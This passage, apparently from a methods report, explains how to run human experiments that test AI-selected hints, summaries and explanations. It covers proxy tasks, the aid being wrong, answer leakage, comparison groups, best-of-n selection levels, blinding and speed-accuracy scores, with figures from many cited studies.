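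Researchers should try the questions on two small groups before the main study. People who have the full source should get nearly everything right. If they miss a question, it is probably ambiguous. People who have nothing to read should do little better than guessing. If they do much better, the questions partly measure general knowledge, as they did for the models in the MaxIM experiments. An "I don't know" option also helps, as long as researchers count wrong answers separately, because a patient who has misread a dose may be less likely to phone the hospital and check than one who is unsure of it.

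### The real task and a convenient substitute

Researchers often replace the real task with one that is easier to run. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two directly.

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each. Its judgement came with one of two explanations: pictures of four similar plates, or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone saw each kind of explanation on 12 plates. In the real task, people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves. In the substitute, or *proxy task*, they knew the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. The main analysis covers 183 people on the proxy task and 65 who had explanations on the real one.

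On the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed similar plates, but on the real task 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. Participants were 64% accurate with either AI on the proxy task, while on the real task their accuracy clearly differed between the two whenever the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

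They think this is because predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skim or ignore it. Forward simulation, one of the three tasks in the SimEvals research, is this kind of proxy task, so its human results are weaker evidence about how well an explanation helps people decide for themselves.

Even a small change in procedure may change which aid people prefer. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had on the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them examine the explanations more closely. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to use think-aloud sessions only in the pilot.

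### Items on which the aid is wrong

Some hints will point to the wrong line of code, and a good test measures how people respond to those hints. Buçinca and colleagues did this by making the AI wrong on 6 of the 24 plates.

| Accuracy on the real task (%) | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (18 plates) | 78 | 81 |
| AI wrong (6 plates) | 63 | 48 |

These figures average about 74% and 73% when weighted by the number of plates, and the researchers found no significant difference in overall accuracy. If they had reported only overall accuracy, they would have missed a 15-point gap in people's ability to overrule a mistaken AI.

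The average also depends on how many wrong aids the researcher puts in. If e is the share of aids that are wrong in real use, overall accuracy is

(1 − e) × accuracy when the aid is right + e × accuracy when the aid is wrong.

With the figures above, the similar plates score higher if e is more than one in six, and the ingredient list does if e is less. At 5%, the totals would be about 77% for the similar plates and 79% for the ingredient list. This assumes that the table's figures are accurate and hold at any error rate, but the three-point gap in the top row could be chance, and people may grow less watchful when errors are rare. Even so, the dependence on e is a reason to publish both rows, so that developers can apply their own system's error rate.

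If selection works, selected aids will be wrong less often than random ones. That is part of the benefit, so the main comparison should use the aids as the system produces them, errors included. A separate comparison should test whether people catch errors equally well with selected and random hints. It should include only problems where both hints are wrong, because a problem where even the best of 20 candidate hints is wrong is probably harder than one where a random hint is wrong. If there are too few such problems, researchers should plant some errors.

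### Why ratings are not enough

In the food experiment, 65% of people had more trust in the AI with the ingredient list and 68% found it more helpful, although it made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A developer who wanted people to catch those mistakes but relied on the ratings would have chosen the wrong AI.

People can also be wrong about whether they have understood something. In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, 514 crowdworkers assessed plain-language summaries of ChatGPT's answers. Depending on the summary, 89.5% to 95.7% called it clear, but only 63.0% to 87.4% understood it correctly. So at least a quarter of those who read the least understood summary called it clear but misunderstood it.

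In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) had GPT-4 write maths worksheets for an imaginary eighth-grader with weak algebra. GPT-3.5 estimated the probability that the student would get each of six test questions right after using a worksheet, and the average of the six estimates was the worksheet's score. Over 19 rounds, GPT-4 received the best worksheets so far with their scores and wrote new ones. The scores rose until they levelled off.

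GPT-3.5 predicted a student's success instead of attempting the questions, so it is not quite a reader model here. The researchers chose this approach after running into the competence paradox when GPT-4, prompted to act as a novice, solved about 40% of a quiz after reading six sentences of a lecture.

They then showed people with a teaching background pairs of worksheets from a set of ten and asked which would improve a student's test performance more. Of the 95 who took part, 56 passed an attention check. The predicted test scores correlated with their preferences at r = 0.661, so the model and the teachers broadly agreed. But the teachers could not always tell apart worksheets with predicted scores between 60 and 90, the range in which a system would choose among decent candidates. The correlation is also very uncertain because there were only ten worksheets. A standard 95% interval runs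 from about 0.05 to 0.91.

The bigger problem is that no student used any of the worksheets, so 0.661 is the correlation between predictions and opinions. One published example, with a predicted score of 87, has flaws that both might miss. It supplies the equations for every word problem, although setting up equations is one of the two skills the student is meant to practise. None of its three problems has a sensible answer either. The correct answer to the first is that the zoo has 6.75 zebras. The other published example, with a predicted score of 34, gives crows four legs, but three of its four problems have sensible answers. He-Yueya and colleagues warn that model judgments should not replace tests with students.

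Chess players supplied the ratings in a more recent experiment. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model as a tutor that comments on a player's bad move. A simulated student reads the comment and picks a new move, and the tutor's reward depends on how much better a chess engine rates that move. The researchers compared two simulated students: GPT-5.4 prompted to play the student, and a much smaller model trained on records of real players. In versions tailored to individual players, the smaller model predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4.

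The simulated student's reactions to advice are based less on real players. The game records contain no coaching, so language models wrote the advice, and the researchers trained the student to respond with the engine's best move, which it does 91% of the time. It is unknown whether a real player would do the same, and if the simulated student is too easy to teach, mediocre advice could score well.

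Eight competitive players rated comments from three tutors without knowing which was which. They produced 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions.

| Tutor | No misleading factual error (%) | Teaching quality (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7 | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Rewarded through GPT-5.4 | 71.6 | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Rewarded through the trained student | 90.5 | 3.31 | 3.93 |

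The tutor rewarded through GPT-5.4 was less accurate than the tutor it started from, which had been trained on example comments but not with reinforcement learning. The gap in the full data is three ratings out of 74, which could easily be chance. Among the three strongest players the gap is larger (56.7% against 70.0%), but that is still only four ratings out of 30.

The tutor in the bottom row did far better, though not necessarily because its simulated student was more realistic. Its reward had two extra parts. One penalised errors in describing the board, and the other favoured a Socratic style, which teaches through questions. The players then rated factual accuracy and fit to a student who likes Socratic teaching. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra parts work because they draw on the trained student's internal representations. They may be right, but the experiment has no tutor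 trained without the extra parts, so it can't separate their contribution from the student's.

No one tested whether the tutor's comments improve a person's chess, either. The scoring method was already available. A player would choose a move, see the tutor's comment, and choose again, and the engine would evaluate both moves.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) shows the sharpest split between what helps models and what people like. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before its answer. The researchers trained four small models on several kinds of trace. Traces from DeepSeek R1 produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, while traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts were among the worst for training. The researchers also had 100 people rate four kinds of trace,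 with 25 people for each kind. R1's traces got the lowest ratings, with a median of 3.46 out of 5 for "I understood the reasoning", compared with 4.56 for the program's traces.

This is decent evidence that a text can be very useful to a model and unpleasant for a person to read. It is weaker evidence about selected aids, because training on a text is different from using it during a task, and Bhambri and colleagues did not measure whether people answered questions better with one kind of trace than another. A long, tedious trace may still help a patient reader answer correctly.

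Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may stop opening hints they dislike. Participants should rate the hints after the scored task, and the ratings should appear separately in the results so that nobody mistakes them for a measure of benefit.

### Performance with the aid, and learning without it

A patient can reread a discharge summary at any time, so a test should measure how well people answer questions with the summary in front of them. A hint in a programming course should help students with the current program and also with the next one, when they have no hint.

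The 2023 algebra experiment has the basic design for measuring this. Its 77 participants did three problems without help (the *pre-test*), then five with hints, then the original three again without help (the *post-test*). They were randomly assigned hints from either human tutors or ChatGPT, and learning was measured as the gain from pre-test to post-test. Accuracy on the five problems with hints would have been a poor measure because ChatGPT's hints were complete worked solutions, an extreme case of answer leakage, so participants could simply copy them.

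People given the human tutors' hints gained about 24 points in both topics tested. People given ChatGPT's hints gained 11 points in one topic and 2 in the other, but the group that gained 2 had started at 80%.

A larger experiment, Pardos and Bhandari's (2024) *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found the opposite pattern. It analysed results from 274 people across four subjects and added a group without hints. That group gained 1.9 points on average, compared with 11.6 for human hints and 17.0 for ChatGPT's. Only ChatGPT's hints did significantly better than no hints, but the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly.

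The no-hint group's results also cast doubt on some of the earlier gains. In elementary algebra, this group improved by 22.7 points, nearly as much as the 24.6 points with human hints in 2023. Much of that improvement may have come from practice, being told which answers were right, and seeing the same three problems twice. Using new problems of the same type in the post-test would at least remove the advantage of repeating problems.

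Gains can also mislead when groups start from different levels. Overall, people given ChatGPT's hints went from 43.5% to 60.5%, and those given human hints went from 53.5% to 65.1%. The ChatGPT group gained more but still had a lower final score. This is partly because more of that group had been assigned college algebra, the hardest subject. A fairer analysis compares final scores between people who had the same subject and similar pre-test scores.

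(Both experiments also screened out ChatGPT's wrong hints, which made up about 30% of the total. The gains therefore apply to hints that a person has checked, not to ChatGPT's raw output.)

Newer trials show that help can raise people's performance while they have it and lower their performance afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 in a side panel while they worked on a series of problems. The assistant already had each solution, so people could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. On fractions, people with the assistant solved more problems than the control group while they had it. Once it was gone, they did worse, and the same happened in reading comprehension.

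| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after losing the AI (%) | Correct in the control group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57 | 74 |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71 | 77 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76 | 89 |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and anyone with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the AI, so the remaining control group was probably stronger. In the second version, the researchers used a pre-test to decide whom to keep, and the gap shrank to six points. Studies of selected aids should also base exclusions only on what people did before they saw an aid.

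In that second version, 61% of the people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, and there is no sign that the hints taught them anything. People chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude from this comparison that hints are harmless.

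The kind of help also seems to matter in schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reviews a trial with roughly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A tutor that gave more structured support largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Hints that leak the answer raise the model reader's score, so selecting by that score favors them, and a study that only tests people while they can see the hint would favor them too.

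People may not notice that they have learned little. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game scored by the number of discs they held. Those who had practised with an AI did not do reliably better than the others once they played alone (0.25 more discs per game, 95% interval −0.58 to 1.09), but they rated their own success higher. Across 97 participants, those who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.307).

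To test selected hints in a course, researchers could give everyone a pre-test, let them practise with either selected or random hints, and finish with new problems and no hints. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, so a second test about a week later would be valuable. Adding that test would require plenty of spare participants. Pardos and Bhandari's 2024 experiment took a single session of less than nine minutes on average, and they still had to exclude 30% of their recruits, most of them for skipping the pre-test or post-test.

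## Which comparison groups show that the selection helped?

A study can show that selection helped only if it includes a group that gets aids picked at random from the same generator's candidates. These aids differ from the selected ones only in that the reader model did not choose them. If the comparison group gets no aid, a better result with selected aids may mean only that any aid is better than none.

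Other groups are useful for other questions.

| Comparison group | What participants get | What it means if people do better with selected aids |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The task only | The selected aid is better than nothing |
| Source text | The full document behind a summary | The summary is better than the original |
| Unselected aid | A random candidate from the same generator | Selection helped |
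| Human-written aid | An aid by a tutor or other expert | The system is better than the human alternative |
| Low-content aid | Text of the same length with nothing useful in it | The content helped, not just the presence of text |
| Bare answer | The answer without an explanation | The aid does more than pass on the answer |

When people repair a program, everyone sees the program, so the unaided and source-text groups are the same. When the aid is a summary, the groups differ because unaided participants must rely on general knowledge, while the source-text group can read the whole report. If the source-text group does as well in the same time as people given the summary, the summary has little value, however much it helped the reader model.

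A human-written aid is the right comparison for a developer who wants to replace human tutors. But it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because hints written by people and by models differ in many other ways. For example, *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) reports that 14.2% of language models' hints in its standard condition revealed the full solution, compared with 5.4% of human hints.

### Splitting the benefit

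Suppose (all numbers invented) that students repair 52% of programs unaided, 60% with an unselected hint and 61% with the best of 64 hints. Then

total benefit = benefit of any hint + selection effect

61 − 52 = (60 − 52) + (61 − 60)

9 = 8 + 1.

The developer could truthfully report a gain of nine points, but students would have gained eight of those points from the first hint the generator wrote, without the reader model or the other 63 candidates.

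The total benefit can also be small when the selection effect is large. If students repaired 52% unaided, 48% with an unselected hint and 53% with a selected one, the total benefit would be one point and the selection effect five. Selection would help a lot by removing harmful hints, but a study whose only comparison group was unaided would miss this.

The randomised experiment by Shu and colleagues on tips for spotting AI-written posts can't be split up like this, because it only compared four training methods with one another. The best method's 63.7% accuracy isn't directly comparable with the 51.3% from the earlier data collection, because people in that stage judged different posts, with tips from different models, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two stages.

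The study had no group that worked without tips, so we can't tell whether the tips helped at all. In the earlier stage, people did worse than guessing on AI-written posts, so the tips may even have misled them. If people would have scored 58% without tips (an invented figure), the best method raised scores by about six points and the other three lowered them.

### Why not compare the best aids with the worst?

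Comparing the highest-scoring aids with the lowest-scoring ones is a good way to find out whether the model reader's scores predict how much the aids help people. But this comparison overstates the benefit of selection, because without selection people would get a random aid.

In the treasure hunt by Zhou and colleagues, each step up in score level, from bad to medium to good, saved people 3.65 moves, so good messages saved about 7.3 moves compared with bad ones. If the three levels are equally common among random messages, a random message is on average as good as a medium one. Picking a good message instead of a random one then saves only 3.65 moves, half the benefit measured against bad messages.

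Comparing the best aid with the worst can exaggerate the benefit of selection much more if a few aids are terrible. Suppose people succeed 20%, 60%, 62% and 62% of the time with four hints (invented numbers). The best hint beats the worst by 42 points, but it beats a randomly chosen one by only 11 on average.

The unaided group in the treasure hunt, who searched without a message, took part in a separate experiment from the people who had messages. Both experiments used the same maps, instructions and recruitment site, but people were not randomly assigned between them, so some of the apparent benefit of having a message could reflect differences between the two sets of recruits. The comparison between score levels is more trustworthy because everyone who had messages saw equal numbers of good, medium and bad ones.

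Putting the unaided questions first for everyone causes a similar problem. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) describes a quiz in which 41 people answered ten questions without hints and then twenty with hints. If they did better on the last twenty, the cause could be the hints, practice or easier questions.

### Checking whether length or mere presence explains the gain

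Selected aids may be longer than random ones, and people may do better with them only because they contain more text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that a model trained on human preferences wrote longer summaries than people did. Controlling for length lowered the share of comparisons the model won by about five points, to around 65%.

One remedy is to add a second unselected-aid group that gets random hints about as long as the selected ones. Some of the extra length may be useful, so the comparison with the ordinary unselected-aid group is still needed.

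Comparing an aid with a low-content version tests whether people benefit from what the text says. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) made this comparison in *Beyond Satisfaction* with 189 people, who were asked to choose the best ages for hypothetical Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the correct ages. One group got nothing else, another also got an explanation with no new information, and the third got a useful explanation instead. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

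People who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people who had seen no explanations was less certain (p = 0.073), although they earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Empty explanations were not significantly better or worse than none. Empty text can still waste people's time or distract them, so a group given empty explanations can't replace a group given none.

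Everyone saw the correct ages, so the group without explanations got only the answers. The experiment therefore also tested whether people learn more from an answer with an explanation than from the answer alone.

### Answer leakage

Selection favours hints that leak the answer, even if few candidates do. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), up to 8% of a small tutor model's hints and about 2% of a larger one's contained the exact answer, despite instructions to both models not to reveal it. If each of 64 candidates has a 2% chance of leaking the answer, there is a 73% chance that at least one will, and that hint is likely to get a top reader score.

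A search for the exact answer also misses aids that give it away indirectly. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) read all 222 pieces of feedback that GPT-5 had written for a set of biology questions. They found that 29 hinted at the correct option, for instance by explaining the facts so fully that only one option remained.

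The most direct way to deal with hints that give away the answer is to discard them before selection. The same filter should apply to the unselected hints, because otherwise the two groups would differ in more than selection.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) shows how much a ranking can change when text that already states the answer is excluded, although the study tested only models. The researchers gave two weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning trace and had them finish the problem. They varied how much of the trace the weak models saw and calculated an average accuracy for each of 12 stronger models. A trace might score well just because it states the answer early, so they recalculated the averages using only openings in which the answer had not yet appeared.

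To find statements of the answer, they used text-matching rules for maths problems and a language model for science and logic questions. When checked against hand-labelled sentences, the rules found 74% of these statements in maths, and the language model found 86% in science and 71% in logic.

The new rankings were similar to the old ones overall, with an average correlation of 0.84. But Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in maths, from first to fourth in logic and from second to ninth in science. The correlation is much less reassuring for picking the best model than for comparing all 12, so a developer making a selection should check whether the winners change.

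A bare-answer group sees only the answer from the hint. If these people do as well as those who see the full hint, the rest of the hint adds nothing to performance on that task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control with a model reader. The model used various explanations to predict how a classifier would label short texts. To stop it from solving the task directly, the researchers replaced labels such as "surgeon" with codes such as "Class_0". They then added a trivial explanation that only matched the codes to the original labels. This explanation scored higher than every real explanation method, though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

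For a decision that people make once, tips may not help more than the model's answer alone. One of the generators that Shu and colleagues trained classified 85.7% of test posts correctly by itself. If people had seen only its verdict and always followed it, they would have been far more accurate than they were with the best tips (63.7%). Tips could still be preferable if people need to judge for themselves or learn the skill, but a study would have to measure that separately.

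**Analysing leaking and non-leaking aids separately.** Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed this method for explanations of a model's output. They count an explanation as leaking if a reader model can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. For each kind of explanation, they calculate how much it improves the reader's accuracy over the question alone. The final score is

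½ × (average gain from leaking explanations + average gain from non-leaking explanations).

Equal weights keep the more common kind from dominating the average. But Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human-written explanations in one of their datasets leak, so half of the score would depend on the remaining 3%. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage can undermine the average. Publishing the two gains separately, with the number of explanations in each group, is safer.

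Even then, leaking and non-leaking aids may belong to different questions. Furuhashi and colleagues gave their feedback to 321 high-school students, who tried again after a wrong answer. The published figures imply that students then chose correctly 51% of the time after leaking feedback and 54% of the time after non-leaking feedback. Leaks were especially common in questions that asked students to match items, and those questions may have been harder, so the difference probably doesn't mean that leaks make feedback worse. To avoid this problem, researchers can compare selected and random hints only on questions where neither hint leaks.

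### Testing several levels of selection

A study with one selected-aid group can test whether that amount of selection helps, but not whether less would have helped more. Testing that requires several levels of selection, such as the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates. The best of 1 is a random candidate, so it serves as the unselected-aid group.

The invented example might then look like this.

| Hint | Reader model succeeds (%) | Students succeed (%) |
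|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 52 |
| Best of 1 | 45 | 60 |
| Best of 4 | 60 | 63 |
| Best of 16 | 71 | 64 |
| Best of 64 | 80 | 61 |

Choosing the best of 4 or the best of 16 gives a benefit of three or four points over the best of 1, but the benefit shrinks by the best of 64 even though the reader score keeps rising. A researcher who tested only the best of 1 and the best of 64 would conclude that selection is hardly worth the effort. A developer with these results would probably use the best of 4, since the best of 16 needs four times as many candidates for one more point.

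Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisers to different degrees against a model of human preferences. People liked the summaries more at first, but liked them less as the optimisation continued. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns of the same problem in best-of-n selection. A larger n makes it more likely that at least one candidate is strong, but if the score is flawed, picking the top scorer can make things worse.

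Each level has four times as many candidates as the one before because extra candidates bring diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that, if scores follow a bell curve, the best of n candidates is on average at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and close to that for large n. The actual averages are about 1.0 standard deviations for the best of 4, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 2.3 for the best of 64. Testing the best of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would cover a much narrower range.

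Ties in the reader score can spoil this design. If the reader makes only ten attempts with each hint, many hints may score ten out of ten. If one hint in ten does, a set of 16 will include a perfect hint 81% of the time, so going up to 64 adds very little selection pressure. More attempts per hint or harder tests would separate the top hints.

The chosen hint's score is also partly luck. If the reader had a 50% chance of success with each of 64 hints, the best hint would average about 8.5 successes in ten attempts. Researchers should therefore run the reader again on the chosen hints and use only the new attempts to compare its gains with people's. They can then plot both gains against the number of hints the reader chose from, starting at one, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does for two automatic scores.

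It may be possible to predict the start of the human curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate it from a small set of texts that several people have rated. Their formula is

gain in human rating ≈ A√d + Bd.

d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection has changed the mix of texts that people see. A is larger when the automatic score follows human ratings more closely. When A is positive, a negative B means the gains begin to level off. On new texts, the formula predicted ratings better than a version without B.

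But the main tests stop at d = 0.10, which is very weak selection. If no candidates tie, the best of n has d = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for the best of 2 and 3.2 for the best of 64. The rating formula also doesn't predict task performance, so it can't replace a human test at the levels of selection a developer plans to use.

### Blinding, and which aid each item gets

*Blinding* means keeping people from knowing which condition they are in. Participants should not know whether a hint was selected, or whether a person or a model wrote it, and all hints should look the same on screen. Whoever checks the hints for leaks should not know which ones were selected either. Unaided participants can't be blinded, and they may try less hard because they can see that they have no hint. This is another reason to consider a low-content group.

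Every item should appear in every condition, and researchers should randomly assign which kind of aid each participant gets for it. Otherwise the selected hints might end up on the easier items. This could happen with a system like the 2023 programming tutor, which withheld its hint for about a quarter of the buggy programs in the algorithm exercises because no candidate passed the check. Those programs are probably harder than the rest, so if researchers dropped them from the selected group but kept them in the unselected group, selection would look better than it is.

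In the unselected group, each participant should see a newly drawn random hint for each item. If everyone sees the same one, an unusually bad draw can distort the result for that item. For the same reason, it is better to generate several batches of candidates per item and select a hint from each than to rely on a single selected hint.

Finally, researchers should check that random assignment worked. Shu and colleagues' four groups ranged from 119 to 230 people. If everyone had the same chance of joining each group, a split this uneven would almost never happen. The chances may have been unequal, which would be harmless if they stayed the same throughout. Or more people may have left early in some groups than in others, in which case those who stayed may no longer be comparable. Reporting how many people were assigned to each group, and how many of them made at least one decision, would help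 show which explanation is right.

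## How should accuracy and time be weighed?

Researchers should report accuracy and total time separately, then combine them using a weight they set before collecting any data. The weight is how much accuracy the people who will use the aid would give up to save one minute.

Accuracy and time need to be considered together, because people can usually get more answers right by working more slowly (the *speed-accuracy trade-off*). A long hint with useless content may still raise students' accuracy by making them slow down and check their work. A researcher who looks only at accuracy would wrongly credit the hint's content. That researcher would also miss the benefit of a clear hint that lets students finish in half the time with the same accuracy.

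Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, describe the trade-off as a curve. Accuracy starts at the level of guessing, climbs quickly as people take more time, and then levels off. For a task where guessing never works, a simple version is

accuracy = L × (1 − e^(−g(t − t₀))),

where t is the time spent, L is the highest accuracy people can reach, g is how quickly accuracy climbs, and t₀ is the time that passes before they make any progress. A better aid changes the curve, while a more careful participant only moves along it.

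In an invented example, people with aid A solve 70% of problems in an average of 60 seconds, and people with aid B solve 74% in 90 seconds. A single curve with L = 75%, g = 0.054 per second and t₀ = 9.5 seconds passes through both points, so the aids could be equally good, and B's readers could have solved more only because they took longer. To find out, researchers could have people answer at set times, such as 60, 90 and 180 seconds, and compare the two aids' curves. If people with aid A also reach 74% at 90 seconds, B has no advantage at that time.

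### Count the time spent reading

Timing should start when the aid appears, so that it includes the time people spend reading the aid. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted things like whether a student would pass a course, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some also got an explanation, which appeared word by word to encourage them to read it, and their timer started only when the whole explanation was on screen. The delay averaged about 0.06 seconds per word, so the recorded time would leave out about six seconds for a 100-word explanation. The recorded times therefore can't show how much longer people took with an explanation than with the prediction alone.

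A timer can also record more than reading time. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), the timer kept running while people entered their ratings, and nothing stopped them from switching to another browser tab. Explanations raised the median time on a page by 6% in the main sample of 128 people and by 80% to 158%, depending on the scenario, in another sample of 63. It is hard to know how much of either increase was reading. Separate timestamps for opening the aid, starting the task and submitting the answer would help, along with a record of when people leave the page.

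Separate timestamps can also reveal changes that cancel out. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), people answered questions about documents better with an AI aid, but their total time did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that people found the relevant details faster, then spent the saved time double-checking.

If the system selects aids on request, the time students spend waiting for them also counts. Trying dozens of candidates on a reader model may keep a student waiting for a minute, and a study that prepares all its hints in advance won't measure that delay. Researchers should add the expected wait to the time for selected hints.

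### Limit each item, limit the session, or set no limit

With a *fixed limit per item*, everyone has the same maximum time for each problem, and the result is the number of problems they solve. This suits jobs with a real deadline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment with a limit of five minutes per claim. After that, the evidence and the AI's explanation disappeared and participants had to decide.

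Short aids have an advantage under a strict time limit. Suppose people read 240 words a minute, so a 40-word hint takes 10 seconds and a 200-word hint takes 50. Under a two-minute limit, the long hint leaves 70 seconds for the problem instead of 110, a loss of over a third. Under a ten-minute limit, it leaves 550 seconds instead of 590, a loss of about 7%. If selection tends to pick longer hints, it could therefore help people under the longer limit and hurt them under the shorter one. People had 45 seconds to check a maths solution in the prover-verifier study, and students had ten minutes to judge a program in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, so different texts could easily work best in the two settings.

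Time pressure also changes how people use help. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some saw an AI's recommendation with the puzzle, while others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. In their second experiment, with 316 people, the two kinds of help did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy without timers on screen. With timers, people who saw the recommendation at the start were faster, but they followed it more often when it was wrong or second-best. A strict time limit could similarly make people more likely to accept a bad hint. A study's time limit should be close to the one in real use, and researchers who don't know the real limit should test at least two.

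With *free time*, people work for as long as they like and the researchers record how long they take. This is closest to how people use most hints and summaries. But the result depends on how much participants care about being right. Someone who gets a flat fee for an online study earns more per hour by rushing, while a student with a deadline tomorrow may check everything twice. A bonus for correct answers makes rushing less attractive, but the size the researchers choose for it affects how participants balance speed and accuracy.

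In a *fixed total session*, everyone works for the same amount of time and completes as many problems as they can. The outcome is how much people get done, or learn, in that time. It already accounts for the time spent reading hints, because reading a hint leaves less time for other problems. Researchers should randomise the order of the problems, since slower participants won't reach the last ones.

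*Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study calculus practice. After solving each problem, one group went straight to the next one, another picked the right explanation of the answer from a menu, and a third wrote its own explanation and got feedback from a language model. All three groups practised for 60 minutes.

| Group | People | Problems completed | Test before (%) | Test after (%) |
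|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 29 | 58.9 | 75.2 | 84.6 |
| Explanation from a menu | 35 | 43.8 | 75.4 | 81.3 |
| Written explanation | 28 | 16.9 | 76.0 | 85.2 |

People who wrote explanations completed fewer than a third as many problems as the first group but improved by about the same amount. For students who have a fixed hour to study and want to do well on the test, the two methods are therefore about equally good. It would be misleading to judge the methods for these students by problems solved per hour, which makes writing explanations look far worse than ordinary practice, or by improvement per problem, which makes it look more than three times as good.

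A design that fixed the number of problems would have hidden this. At the rates in the table, 20 problems would take about 20 minutes without explanations and 71 minutes with written ones. If the group with written explanations had done better, the extra 51 minutes could have been the reason.

The one sign that writing helped came from new problems that didn't contain enough information for an answer. On these, people who had practised writing explanations explained their reasoning better, by 11.9 points out of 100. The evidence for this is thin. Chen, Tang and colleagues report p = 0.030, but their t value of 2.06 corresponds to about 0.04. In addition, a language model graded the explanations on the same scale as the feedback during practice, so this group may partly have learned what scores well. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right answer to these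 problems.

### Combining the two into one score

Psychologists have proposed several scores that combine speed and accuracy. The table applies five of them to the invented example. We assume that right and wrong answers take equally long, and that a typical person's time varies across problems with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. We also assume that, across people, average accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and average time has one of 25 seconds.

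| Score | Formula | Aid A | Aid B | Better aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per minute | correct answers ÷ total minutes | 0.70 | 0.49 | A |
| Inverse efficiency score (lower is better) | average time for correct answers ÷ share correct | 86 | 122 | A |
| Linear integrated speed-accuracy score (lower is better) | average time for correct answers + share wrong × (S_time ÷ S_error) | 87 | 113 | A |
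| Balanced integration score | standardised accuracy − standardised time | 0.4 | −0.4 | A |
| Utility, at 4 points per minute | accuracy − price × minutes | 66 | 68 | B |
| Utility, at 12 points per minute | accuracy − price × minutes | 58 | 56 | A |

*Correct answers per minute* is an easy score to understand and a sensible one when wrong answers do no harm. Otherwise it can reward guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a person who guesses every five seconds gets six right per minute, while someone who takes 20 seconds and is right 90% of the time gets 2.7.

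The *inverse efficiency score* divides time by accuracy. *Telephone Games* (Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk, 2026) traces its formula to a 1983 book, which presented it as an illustration but was later cited as though it had recommended the score. Many psychologists use the score to correct for the speed-accuracy trade-off, but simulations show that it does this badly and mostly reflects time. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found the same in real data from tests of how well people estimate quantities. The score also ignores time spent on wrong answers, so if a confusing hint makes someone waste ten minutes and then fail, those ten minutes aren't counted.

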